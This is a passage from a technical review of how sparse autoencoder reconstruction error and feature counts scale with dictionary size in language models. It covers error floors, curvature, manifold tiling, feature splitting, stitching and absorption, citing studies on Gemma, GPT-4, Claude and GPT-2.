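At four other layers of Gemma 2, the nonlinear error fell somewhat as n grew rather than staying constant, though those layers have too few SAEs to be sure. Training data also affects the error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared SAEs trained only on clinical text with the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B. The specialised SAEs left less error on clinical text, and less of that error was linear. The general SAEs had evidently missed structure that a dictionary could represent, so some linear error that looks permanent may depend on the text an SAE is trained on.

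Interpretability researchers often call the unexplained remainder dark matter, but Shi and colleagues warn that published figures for it use different denominators and aren't interchangeable. They also argue that connecting the floor to superposition requires further assumptions, because standard results about recovering superposed features with a linear decoder don't apply to a nonlinear SAE.

### Curvature and the slope of the curve

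Zaher and colleagues propose a geometric cause for the remaining error. A sparse code adds up a few fixed directions, so the reconstructions that any one set of active latents can produce form a flat region. If the activations lie on a curved surface, each flat region fits only a small patch of it.

They tested this on the 844 SAEs to which they had fitted power laws, which cover all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer they estimated two properties of the activations:

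- *Intrinsic dimension* is the number of independent ways to move while staying on the surface: one for a curve, two for a sheet. They estimated it from each activation's distances to its two nearest neighbours.
- *Curvature* is how quickly the surface bends away from a flat fit. They estimated it by fitting a flat region to the 30 nearest neighbours of each activation and another to the 200 nearest, and measuring how much worse the larger fit was.

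They then tested whether these properties predicted how steeply error fell with n at k = 50. Curvature alone accounted for 98% of the variation in slope between layers in the 2B model and 93% in the 9B model. Error fell less steeply in layers with higher curvature.

Curvature and slope both change smoothly from layer to layer, so they could agree simply because both vary with depth. A flexible curve based only on a layer's position fitted the slopes even better, explaining 99% of the variation in both models. Zaher and colleagues therefore held out blocks of neighbouring layers, excluded the layers bordering each block, and predicted the slopes inside it from the remaining layers. Intrinsic dimension and curvature together explained 83% of the variation in the held-out slopes in the 2B model and 96% in the 9B model. The best prediction from depth alone explained 18% in the 9B model and did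 worse than guessing the average in the 2B model.

This is good evidence that geometry carries information about the slope beyond what position alone provides. The evidence that geometry causes the slope is weaker, because the geometric measures predicted none of the small variation that remained after the researchers removed the smooth trend with depth.

Most of these slopes also come from only two dictionary sizes (16,000 and 65,000 latents for 2B, 16,000 and 128,000 for 9B), so they mix the reducible error with the floor. Suppose the reducible error halves from 0.2 to 0.1 between two sizes. With no floor, the total error halves too. With a floor of 0.3, it falls only from 0.5 to 0.4. A layer with a higher floor would therefore seem to improve more slowly, even if its reducible error fell at the same rate.

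### Floors at six layers

Zaher and colleagues had enough dictionary sizes to fit the full formula, including a floor, at six layers, three in each model. At the three layers of the 2B model, the exponents of the reducible error were nearly equal, between 0.38 and 0.40. Fits without a floor had given exponents from 0.23 down to 0.12 at those layers, so almost all of the apparent difference in slope came from their floors. The corrected exponents are about twice the 0.181 that the GPT-4 formula gives at k = 50, which is another reason to doubt that the models share an exponent.

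Within each model, layers with higher curvature and higher intrinsic dimension had higher floors. Three layers can be ranked in only six ways, so random rankings would match in both models one time in 36. Curvature and dimension also rank the layers identically, so the floors can't show which of the two matters.

The fitted floors depend heavily on the largest dictionaries, which are the least reliable. If those dictionaries stopped training too early, their excess error raises the right-hand end of the curve, which can look like a floor. The researchers also discarded 19 of the 212 data points before fitting because they were inconsistent with the formula. For example, error sometimes rose as n grew. Most of the discarded points came from the two largest sizes, about 524,000 and 1 million latents.

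They compared the formula with alternatives that have no constant, including a sum of two power laws. The formula with the constant scored best at five of the six layers on a measure that penalises extra parameters. However, with at most seven sizes per layer, a power law as shallow as the one for Gaussian noise is hard to tell from a constant, and the penalty favours the simpler formula.

### A test on artificial surfaces

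Real layers with high curvature also tend to have high intrinsic dimension. To separate the two, Zaher and colleagues built 150 artificial surfaces in a 128-dimensional space. They started with flat sheets of 4 to 16 dimensions and bent all but 13 of them by adding waves in random directions. They chose the height of the waves independently of the sheet's dimension. They then trained TopK SAEs with k = 32 and 256 to 4,096 latents, using the same stopping rule for every size so that unequal training budgets could not distort the results.

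| Share of variation explained by | Dimension alone | Curvature alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate at which error fell with n | 82% | 9% | 90% |
| Error left at 4,096 latents | 23% | 51% | 76% |

Dimension mainly determined how fast the error fell, and curvature mainly determined how much error remained at the largest size. On the flat sheets the normalised error was below 0.00002, as expected when k is larger than the sheet's dimension.

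The percentages include only the 113 curved surfaces with at least seven dimensions, because 32 active latents are enough to cover the bending of surfaces with fewer. A surface with d dimensions can bend in up to d(d + 1)/2 further directions, so a code needs up to 6 + 21 = 27 active latents to cover the surface and its bends when d is 6, and up to 7 + 28 = 35 when d is 7. The six Gemma layers had estimated dimensions of about 15 to 26, and even 15 dimensions could require 135 active latents. Increasing k, the number of active latents, would cover more of the bends, which is one reason a floor should depend on k.

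Zaher and colleagues conclude only that extra latents slowly reduce the error from curvature over the sizes people can train, and they leave the infinite case open. The experiment doesn't show that any of this error would remain whatever the dictionary. An earlier abstract described an irreducible residual that any sparse linear approximation of a curved surface must leave, and an appendix to the later version still argues that infinitely many latents would not remove it, because k latents span only a flat region. But an SAE can use different latents at each point, so the covering argument applies to curved surfaces too.

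Each of these artificial surfaces is a single continuous object, built without a list of separate features. An SAE's error on it still falls gradually with n and can be substantial even at the largest size. A language model could therefore produce the same kind of curve without containing a definite number of features.

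## What kinds of underlying structure produce a power law?

A power law in reconstruction error can come from many separate features, each rarer than the last, or from a few curved features that an SAE covers with more and more latents. Each extra latent captures a new feature if the features are separate, but only adds detail to one already found if they are curved. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, include both cases in one model. It predicts which kind of structure will determine the slope of the error curve, but the prediction depends on two numbers that nobody has measured reliably.

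### A list of features in order of frequency

Michaud and colleagues assume that an activation is a sum of features, each present on a small share of inputs. They also assume that each latent responds to a single feature and that different features occupy perpendicular parts of the space. Errors on different features then add up, by Pythagoras's theorem, so the total error is the sum of each feature's frequency times the error that remains when it occurs. Training an SAE then amounts to deciding how many latents to allocate to each feature.

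In the simplest case, every feature is either absent or present with strength 1. A feature without a latent adds one unit of error each time it occurs, a feature with a latent adds none, and a second latent for the same feature does not reduce the error further. (A sparsity penalty would only rescale this error and add a constant.) The best dictionary of n latents therefore has one latent for each of the n most common features.

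Suppose the i-th most common feature has frequency c × i^(−(1+a)). The error is then the combined frequency of all the features that have no latent:

error = sum of c × i^(−(1+a)) over all i > n ≈ (c/a) × n^(−a)

The width exponent α equals the frequency exponent a. Both were 1 in the earlier example of people's names, since the frequencies 1/(i(i+1)) fall roughly as i^(−2) and the error was 1/(n+1). On this account, GPT-4's exponent of 0.163 at k = 32 would mean that a feature ten times further down the list is about 15 times rarer.

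That reading of the GPT-4 exponent is too simple. Squared error depends on a feature's strength as well as its frequency, so the best dictionary may include a rare, strong feature and leave out a common, weak one. The exponent also rises with k. Feature frequencies don't depend on k, so something other than the frequency tail must cause that rise.

The assumption of perpendicular features is false for any model in superposition, but the ordering may not depend on it. Peng and colleagues also predict that dictionaries recover the most common features first, assuming only that small sets of feature directions stay well separated. This ordering produces a power law only if the feature frequencies also fall off in the right way.

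### Rare concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues tested the ordering on their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. They chose 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables), keeping to single words with few other meanings. To look for a concept's latent, they prompted the model with the concept's name and took the five most active latents. Claude wrote a description of each, and a human rater judged whether any description picked out the concept. They compared the results with how often each word appeared in text resembling the SAEs' training data.

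Common concepts almost always had a latent, and rare ones usually didn't. In each dictionary, a concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, with about 12 million live latents, that is a little rarer than once in 12 million tokens. When the researchers rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the curves relating a concept's frequency to its chance of having a latent roughly coincided for the three dictionaries. They inferred that a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

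These results also loosely constrain a. If the rarest feature in a dictionary has rank n, its frequency is proportional to n^(−(1+a)). Live latents increased about 11-fold from the smallest dictionary to the largest, so the threshold frequency should fall 11-fold if a is 0, 17-fold if a is 0.163 and 39-fold if a is 0.5. Curves that coincide after rescaling by live latents suggest a small a, though a rough match on a logarithmic scale is too imprecise to distinguish 11 from 17.

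The SAEs' training text closely resembled Claude's, so the experiment leaves two possible explanations for a missing latent. The concept may have appeared too rarely in the SAE's training text for the SAE to learn it, or Claude may never have formed a feature for it.

Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic suggested in July 2024 that the list of features continues far beyond what these dictionaries found. The largest dictionary had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude could answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections. They guessed each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places. That would mean at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary had found, or more than a billion, nearly all of them very rare. Features for memorised passages could add many more. Olah and Jermyn thought the vast majority of features might be too rare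 for any practical dictionary to find.

The estimate assumes that each place has its own feature. Claude could instead identify a coffee shop by combining broader features, just as several broad latents can together identify a London borough. In that case, knowing about more places would not require more features.

### A finite total hidden in the curve

Suppose the list does end, after M features. A dictionary with n latents then misses only the features from n + 1 to M. Writing C for c/a, and B for any error that no latent removes, the error for n below M is:

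error = C × (n^(−a) − M^(−a)) + B

Rearranging the terms gives:

error = C × n^(−a) + (B − C × M^(−a))

This is a power law in n plus a constant, the same form that Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4. The fit gives a single value for the constant, B − C × M^(−a), and many pairs of B and M produce that value. A short list with a high true floor produces the same curve as an endless list with a lower one until n reaches M, where the short list's error abruptly stops falling.

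With GPT-4's coefficients at k = 32, C is 1.494, a is 0.163 and the fitted constant is 0.199. Three different totals fit equally well:

| Total number of features, M | Error at 16 million latents | Error at 1 billion latents | Error with unlimited latents (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.299 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| 1 billion | 0.299 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| No limit | 0.299 | 0.250 | 0.199 |

A researcher would need a separate estimate of B, accurate to about 0.02, to distinguish a total of 100 million features from 1 billion without training a larger dictionary. Existing ways of splitting up the remaining error are not reliable enough to provide that estimate.

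Compared with an endless list, a finite total of M features lowers the reducible error at n latents by a fraction (n/M)^a, so the effect is smaller when a is larger. With a = 0.5 and 16 million latents, a total of 1 billion features lowers the reducible error by only about 13%, and a total of 100 million lowers it by 40%.

Errors from a finite list of features can resemble a power law even when the feature frequencies would not otherwise produce one. Templeton and colleagues speculate that their results reflect Zipf's law, under which the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i (a = 0). Such a list must end, because otherwise the average input would have infinitely many active features. If the list ends at M, the error is proportional to ln(M/n), which is not a power law. But if M is 1 billion, a power law drawn through the errors at 1 million and 16 million latents has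 an exponent of about 0.19, close to the values for GPT-4. A researcher could easily conclude that the curve has no special size, although the model would have exactly 1 billion features.

### Many latents for one feature

Some features, such as colour or temperature, can vary continuously, and days of the week form a circle in some models' activations. An SAE can represent such a feature manifold with a few latents that together span its subspace, or it can tile the manifold with latents that each respond to a small region. The regions can always be made smaller, so there is no obvious limit to the number of latents that tiling can use.

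Michaud and colleagues suppose that m latents on one manifold leave an error of m^(−b), where b is the tiling exponent. If b is large, a few latents remove nearly all the error, while if b is small, adding more latents keeps reducing it slightly. The artificial surfaces that Zaher and colleagues built, each a single object, are consistent with this.

The model now has to divide latents between manifolds of different frequencies. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, solved the same problem for neural networks that divide their capacity among many tasks, and Michaud and colleagues adapted the solution. If feature i has frequency p_i and m_i latents, one more latent reduces the total error by about b × p_i × m_i^(−(1+b)). In the best dictionary this gain is the same for every feature, because otherwise moving a latent from one feature to another would lower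 the error. It follows that:

m_i is proportional to p_i^(1/(1+b)), and so to i^(−g), where g = (1+a)/(1+b)

Features further down the list get fewer latents, until at some rank D a feature gets only about one. D is the number of features the dictionary finds, and how it grows with n depends on whether g is below or above 1.

If a < b, then g < 1, and the sum of i^(−g) grows without limit as more features are included. The many rarer features therefore take most of the latents. D grows in proportion to n, and the error falls as n^(−a), as it did for separate features.

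If b is below a, g is above 1 and the sum approaches a limit. Each common feature then takes a fixed share of the dictionary as the dictionary grows. Feature i gets roughly n × i^(−g) latents, and setting this number to one gives D proportional to n^(1/g).

| | a below b | b below a |
|---|---|---|
| Error falls as | n^(−a) | n^(−b) |
| Features found grow as | n | n^((1+b)/(1+a)) |
| Latents per feature found | Approaches a constant | Grows without limit |

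With a = 0.5 and b = 0.05, the number of features found grows as n^0.7, so multiplying the number of latents by ten multiplies the number of features found by only five. In a very large dictionary, the most common feature alone takes up about a third of the latents.

Even a single manifold can take up most of a dictionary's latents. In one simulation with a = 0.5, Michaud and colleagues made the most common feature a manifold and all the others simple on-or-off features. About 97 million of the 100 million latents went to the manifold, and the dictionary found only 3 million features.

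If b is 0.05, the 97-millionth latent on the manifold lowers the error by as much as the first latent for the feature at rank 2.9 million, so up to that point it is better to add latents to the manifold than to start on that feature. Under the same assumptions, the manifold would take a smaller share of smaller dictionaries, about half of the latents in a dictionary of 1,600 and three-quarters in one of 40,000.

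None of the latents on the manifold would be dead, so a researcher who counted live latents would overestimate the number of features by a factor of about 33, even though every latent responded to something real.

Brill also proposed a reason why both regimes might occur. Brill represents possible inputs as points on a grid and randomly links neighbouring points, where a link means the network should behave the same way on both. With few links, the points form many separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law, which resembles a list of features. With many links, one cluster dominates, which resembles a single manifold. At the threshold between these two cases, and with many dimensions, the equivalent of a is 1, and the equivalent of b for a standard network is about 1. That would put neural networks on the boundary between the regimes. But the exponents measured for SAEs are far lower,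 so we can't tell from the theory which regime SAEs are in.

### Tiling in artificial data

To test whether SAEs tile manifolds, Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle of radius 1. The loss fell gradually as they added latents and levelled off only after dozens. The latents spread around the circle, and each fired on a shorter arc as their number grew.

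Four latents are enough to rebuild the circle exactly, as in the earlier example of the disc, so adding more reduces the loss mainly by lowering the penalty. With four latents pointing along the axes, a point halfway between two of them needs a value of 0.71 on each, which adds up to 1.41. A latent pointing straight at the point needs only a value of 1. Averaged over the circle, the values needed for exact reconstruction add up to 1.27 with four evenly spaced latents, 1.05 with eight and 1.01 with 24. The sum can't go below 1, so adding more latents soon makes almost no difference.

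Higher-dimensional spheres take far more latents to cover. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. Between 100 and 10,000 latents they measured a b of roughly 0.05, so a hundredfold increase in latents lowered the loss by only about 21%. This slope can't continue forever, because the penalty has the same lower limit as on the circle, but it could last well beyond any practical dictionary size. If real models contain common features like these, even a small a of 0.1 would put SAEs in the regime where tiling crowds out rarer features.

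Michaud and colleagues repeated the experiment with points that also varied in intensity, at distances between 0.5 and 2 from the centre. This time the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. JumpReLU SAEs gave the same result.

The likely reason is that the encoders in these SAEs compare each latent's input with a fixed threshold. On a hollow sphere, a high threshold makes a latent fire only on points close to its own direction. If intensity varies, a latent sensitive enough to fire on a weak point in its own direction, at distance 0.5 from the origin, will also fire on a strong point at distance 2 up to 75 degrees away. It can't be selective for a small region at every intensity, so tiling fails even though it would still lower the penalty.

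Intensity probably varies in real models. Olah argued in the same update from Anthropic that for a curved feature to add linearly to others, every point on it must be able to shrink towards zero as the feature weakens. Michaud and colleagues call the early levelling off probably the strongest argument against harmful tiling, but they didn't test TopK SAEs, the kind trained on GPT-4. A TopK encoder keeps the largest values whatever the overall intensity, so a fixed threshold would not prevent it from tiling. Tiling could also let it use fewer active latents on one feature, leaving more for others.

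The strength of the L1 penalty, which researchers choose, can also affect whether the measured number of features levels off as the dictionary grows. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares enlarging the dictionary to measuring a coastline with finer rulers, which makes the coast seem longer. It describes SAEs on a network of 64 neurons, trained on an artificial task that limits how many meaningful features there can be. With a penalty of 0.1 or more, the measured number of features levelled off. With a penalty of 0.01, it kept rising up to the largest dictionary, 16 times the number of neurons, even though the number of true features was limited.

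Giving each manifold its own group of latents does not reliably solve the problem either. In block-sparse dictionaries, latents come in groups that switch on together, so one group could in principle hold a whole manifold. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) tests this on artificial data with 128 features, four active at a time. Some features spread over several groups even with exactly 128 groups, and increasing the number to 256 or 512 didn't help. When the researchers allowed eight active groups, every feature spread over more than one.

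### Measuring the exponents in real models

Firing frequencies seem like a natural way to measure a. Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they fired, then measured the slope of frequency against rank on logarithmic axes between ranks 100 and 10,000. The slope was −0.74 for the SAE with 16,000 latents and −0.57 for the one with 32,000.

They interpret these slopes as an a of about 0.5 to 0.7, but their own formula has frequencies falling as i^(−(1+a)), which gives a = −0.26 and −0.43. A negative a can't describe an infinite list, because the frequencies would again add up to infinity. With a finite list, the error curve would steepen on logarithmic axes as n approached M, but the Gemma 2 curves flatten.

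The frequencies of latents are therefore a poor guide to the frequencies of features, at least over this range. The change in slope between the two dictionaries also suggests this. If each latent matched one feature and dictionaries learned the most common features first, ranks 100 to 10,000 would contain the same features in both dictionaries, and the slope would stay the same. Tiling could distort the slope by dividing one common feature among many less frequent latents. So could feature absorption, in which a broad latent fails to fire on some inputs because a narrower latent fires instead.

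Vision models give much steeper slopes. *Visual Words Meet BM25* (2026) counts how many images each SAE latent appears in, across seven datasets, and fits power laws with exponents between 1.20 and 2.32, which would correspond to an a between 0.20 and 1.32. These frequencies are counted over images rather than tokens, and they too are frequencies of latents. Artificial benchmarks can't show how often features occur in real models, because their designers choose the frequencies. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), for example, uses a Zipf-like distribution by default.

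Michaud and colleagues also tried a more speculative way to estimate *a*. If the features in a language model are the same units that the model acquires as it grows, it should be possible to estimate *a* from the scaling law for the model's own loss. Published exponents for language models range from 0.07 to 0.34, so *a* would be small, but nobody has shown that the features and the acquired units are the same.

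Evidence about b has to come from signs of tiling. If many latents share a low-dimensional manifold, their directions should be close together. Michaud and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each latent's direction and its nearest neighbour's (1 means parallel, 0 means perpendicular) in Gemma Scope SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. The similarities were higher than for random directions, but very few were close to 1. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents with a similarity above 0.97. In the dictionary they examined closely, which had about 262,000 latents, the nearest neighbour of every such latent was dead. Many of the live ones fired on single digits or letters. Michaud and colleagues wondered whether the SAE had begun to tile a manifold before the sparsity penalty killed one latent of each pair.

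This is good evidence against fine tiling of circles and other simple shapes, but weaker evidence against tiling in more dimensions. Ten thousand directions placed at random on a sphere in eight dimensions would typically be about 20 degrees from their nearest neighbours, a cosine similarity of about 0.94. A manifold could therefore use thousands of latents without any two being nearly parallel. Spheres of this kind also had the lowest measured b.

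On Inception-v1, an image classifier, a meaningful fraction of the latents had a nearly parallel neighbour. These latents may have been tiles, or just duplicates, which an L1 penalty does little to prevent.

### Two manifold studies

The clearest case of a real manifold that resisted further tiling is in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters in the current line on a twisting curve. The researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variance among the averages. When they replaced the part of an activation that encoded one count with the part for another, the model changed where it broke the line, which shows that it uses the curve.

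The dictionary came from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that reads several layers at once, and had 10 million latents. Only ten of them were needed to follow the curve closely. Each fired over a range of counts, the ranges widened as the line got longer, and usually two were active at a time.

Gurnee and colleagues then compared three dictionaries of different sizes and found that all three divided the curve in nearly the same way. They called this division "in some sense *canonical*" and suggested that the start of the line anchors it. They concluded that the runaway tiling described by Michaud and colleagues does not happen here.

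The finding matters for the stability test because the latents kept their ranges as the dictionary changed size. It is weaker evidence about tiling in general, because a curve has only one intrinsic dimension and the circle experiment had already shown that extra latents soon stop reducing the loss on such shapes. The model's character count is also imprecise, with a typical error of five characters when probes read it from the activations, so narrower latents might not reduce the loss much.

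The division was not completely fixed either. Gurnee and colleagues found three latents that all fired at around 20 to 45 characters. One fired on lines of every width, one fired more on long lines, and one fired more near the end of the line. So an extra latent can combine the count with another variable instead of dividing the count more finely.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked at more manifolds and found a less tidy picture. They trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with dictionaries 8 and 16 times the activation dimension and 64 to 256 active latents. The manifolds they studied included days, years, colours and temperatures. They distinguish three ways an SAE can represent one:

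- *Capture*: a small, fixed group of latents spans the whole manifold.
- *Shattering*: different latents cover separate regions, with little overlap.
- *Dilution*: many redundant latents overlap, and no small group accounts for the whole.

To find out which applied, Bhalla and colleagues added latents one at a time, always picking the one that explained the most remaining variance in the manifold. If an SAE had captured a manifold, the reconstruction would have stopped improving once there were as many latents as dimensions the manifold spans. On average it kept improving well past that point, so they classified the SAEs as diluted. In the manifold of calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that fired on every tenth year, tracking the last digit, and others that tracked the decade.

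Bhalla and colleagues created artificial data by mixing 48 known manifolds in 128 dimensions, then trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on it. The SAEs captured the manifolds best when k, the number of latents active for each input, was around 4. The manifolds shattered at lower k and became diluted at higher k. The number of latents per feature therefore depends on the researcher's settings as well as on the model.

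These results make it hard to treat the number of latents as a number of features, but they don't measure b. Harmful tiling means that common manifolds take up more latents as the dictionary grows, but the two dictionary sizes for Llama differ only by a factor of two. Dilution could also be the same at every dictionary size. If every manifold always took three times as many latents as it needed, the number of features found would still grow in proportion to n.

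The number of features also depends on what counts as one. Olah points out that each point on a manifold could count as a separate feature, since it has a fixed meaning and its own direction. A circle would then contain infinitely many features, so the count is definite only if the whole circle counts as one feature.

### Opposite models with the same curve

In the model of Michaud and colleagues, the slope of the error curve is the smaller of a and b. A measured slope of 0.163 could be either, and the three cases below produce it in different ways:

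| | Separate features, a = 0.163 | Manifolds of falling frequency, a = 0.5, b = 0.163 | 100 equally common manifolds, b = 0.163 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features in the model | No limit | No limit | 100 |
| Width exponent α | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.163 |
| Growth in features found, from 1 million to 16 million latents | 16 times | About 9 times | None |

The error could also have a floor in any of the three cases. In the last case, the model has a natural number of features, 100, and a dictionary of 1 million latents already represents all of them, with about 10,000 latents for each. In the first case there is no such number, and every new latent represents a new feature. The reducible error falls at the same rate in both, so we can't tell from the error curve alone whether a model has 100 features or infinitely many.

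## What happens to individual features when the dictionary gets larger?

As a dictionary grows, some of its new latents represent things the smaller dictionary missed, while others split or recombine what the smaller dictionary already represented. Some old latents also stop firing on some of the inputs they used to cover. Much of this happens because training rewards an SAE for using few active latents, so a larger dictionary doesn't always mean that the SAE has found more of the model's features.

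### From one base64 latent to many

Bricken and colleagues first described feature splitting by comparing dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents trained on the same layer. One of their examples was base64, a way of encoding data as strings of letters and digits. The smallest dictionary had one latent that fired throughout such strings. The middle one had three, of which one fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third fired more on strings that decode to ordinary text, a pattern the researchers did not see at first. The largest dictionary had many more base64 latents.

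These distinctions matched differences in the model's predictions. The tokeniser joins neighbouring digits into one token, so one digit token rarely follows another in base64. Accordingly, the digit latent raised the probability of a digit coming next much less than the letter latent did. Latents for the word "the" showed the same pattern. In the smallest dictionary, a latent for "the" in mathematical prose raised the probability of words such as "denominator" and "theorem". In the largest, a narrower latent for "the" in writing about machine learning raised the probability of "dataset" and "classifier".

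Latents at one dictionary size could both divide and merge to give the latents at the next, so the splits did not form a neat tree. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealised set of features, but they also considered that some features might be manifolds. In that case, splitting could continue indefinitely, and the search for a correct number of features "may not be well-posed".

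### Are the finest latents the real ones?

According to the conjecture that an idealised set of features exists, the finest latents are the model's real features, and small dictionaries merge them. Alternatively, many fine latents may be combinations of simpler features, which the SAE learns because using one latent for a combination requires fewer active latents than using a separate one for each part.

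Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred latents in one of their larger dictionaries that responded mainly to "the" in different contexts. They noted that the model might represent "the" and the subject of the text separately, and that the L1 penalty might push the SAE to combine them. They nevertheless thought that the model represented some of the combinations as single features. In their one-layer model, the effects of separate features on the next word add up, so a "the" feature and a physics feature could only favour words that follow "the" and words that are common in physics. A dedicated feature could favour the nouns that follow "the" in physics.

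Suppose that every activation is the sum of one of ten colour directions and one of ten shape directions, all perpendicular and of length one. Leaving aside the decoder's offset, two very different dictionaries reconstruct this data exactly:

| Dictionary | Latents | Active on each input | Sum of active values | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent for each colour and each shape | 20 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
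| One latent for each combination | 100 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

The dictionary of combinations lowers an L1 penalty by 29%. Under TopK, it frees one active latent on every input, which the SAE can use to represent something else. With k = 2, 20 latents are enough to remove all the error, but k = 1 requires 100. A researcher who ran the saturation test at k = 1 would count 100 features in data built from 20. If the data also included ten sizes, the SAE could remove all the error with either 30 latents and three active, or 1,000 latents and one active.

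Picking the right dictionary size doesn't necessarily prevent compounds. Suppose there are three perpendicular features of strength 1. Two are common and occur together on 10% of inputs, and the other occurs on 0.1%. A dictionary with three latents could have one for each feature, or it could have one for each common feature and a third for the two combined. With an L1 penalty of 0.1, adding the compound to the two common latents lowers the average loss by about 0.0056, while adding the rare feature lowers it by only 0.0009. Training would favour the compound, leaving the rare feature without a latent even though the dictionary is the right size.

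### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues measured how much of a larger dictionary is new by moving latents from one SAE to another, a method they called stitching. They used eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

An SAE's output is a sum of contributions from its latents, so a latent from a larger SAE can be added directly to a smaller one. The reconstruction error falls if the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacks, but rises if the smaller SAE already represents that information, because the reconstruction then includes it twice.

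Testing every combination of latents would take too much computation, so the researchers compared the latents' directions instead. For each latent in the larger SAE, they found the latent in the smaller SAE with the highest cosine similarity. They called the larger SAE's latent novel if the similarity was below 0.7, and a reconstruction latent, meaning a copy or variant of one in the smaller SAE, if it was above 0.7. For Gemma they set the threshold at 0.4. They chose both thresholds after looking at how well similarity predicted the change in error.

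Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 (43%) were novel compared with the 768-latent dictionary. One of them fired on "make sure", and its closest counterparts in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding all 657 to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) summarises the stitching results as showing that about a third of latents are novel when a dictionary doubles in size.

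If a dictionary doubles in size and every old latent keeps a counterpart, at most half of the larger dictionary can be novel. If a third is novel, two-thirds of the added capacity has gone to new information and the rest to representing old information with more latents. Between 768 and 1,536 latents, the 657 novel latents amount to 86% of the added capacity. Splitting is therefore common, but over these sizes it doesn't use most of the extra latents.

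The similarity rule can misclassify latents in both directions. A compound of two perpendicular features of equal strength has a similarity of 0.71 to each, so it counts as a reconstruction latent even if one of the features is new. A compound of three has a similarity of only 0.58 to each, so it counts as novel even if the smaller dictionary already has all three. In the comparison between the two smallest dictionaries, only 29 of the 657 novel latents raised the error when added alone, but 281 of the 879 reconstruction latents, nearly a third, lowered it and so added information.

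Leask and colleagues could convert a small dictionary into a larger one by adding the larger dictionary's novel latents and then exchanging groups of old latents for their counterparts. The exchanges almost always reduced the number of active latents, as expected if the larger dictionary represents old information in more specialised pieces. Some replacements resembled several old latents at once, which would result from compounding but not from ordinary splitting.

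SAEs of the same size agreed much more closely, with 94% of latents having a counterpart above the 0.7 threshold. This weakens the argument that two training runs are both right if they agree, since dictionaries of the same size, trained under the same pressure for sparsity, could form the same compounds.

### Taking latents apart

If large dictionaries contain compounds, it should be possible to break their latents into parts. Leask and colleagues tried this with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the directions of another SAE's latents instead of on a language model's activations. They trained one with 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, on the GPT-2 dictionary of 49,152 latents. It explained 55% of the variance in the directions, using about four meta-latents for each.

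Many of the resulting parts made sense. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. In a broader test, a language model used descriptions of a latent's parts to pick the matching latent from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

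The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of similar size. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from an ordinary SAE and retrained only the encoder, the meta-SAE's accuracy fell only slightly. Many latents in the large dictionary can therefore be approximately described as combinations of latents from a small one.

The decomposition leaves 45% of the variance unexplained, which could include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. Shared directions also don't prove that a latent is a compound. Bricken and colleagues expected features with similar effects on the model's predictions to point in similar directions. A model could have a single Einstein feature close to its scientist feature because both make some of the same words more likely, and a meta-SAE would still divide it. The meta-latents may not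 be atomic either, since the researchers chose to have 2,304 of them.

### What "no canonical units" means

Leask and colleagues concluded from two results that no dictionary size gives canonical (unique, complete and atomic) units. The novel latents show that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete, and the meta-SAE results suggest that many latents in larger dictionaries are not atomic. Their evidence comes from standard SAEs on two fairly small language models, with dictionaries far smaller than the largest ones for Claude 3 Sonnet.

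It doesn't follow that a language model has no natural number of features. If GPT-2 small had exactly a million features, dictionaries with up to 98,304 latents would keep finding new ones. Compounds in the larger dictionaries don't rule out a definite number either. The data in the colour and shape example has 20 parts by construction, yet a dictionary with one active latent per input needs 100 compounds to reconstruct it. The fault could therefore be in the way SAEs reward sparsity, and the researchers themselves said they were uncertain whether canonical units exist. They recommended either looking for them with other methods or choosing a dictionary size to suit each task. (Uniqueness theorems do identify conditions under which data has only one correct dictionary.)

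### Broad latents with gaps

A latent can also keep its apparent meaning but stop firing on some of the inputs that fit it. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes latents that seemed to detect words starting with a particular letter but did not fire on some of those words. A narrower latent, such as one for a single word, fired instead. The paper calls this feature absorption.

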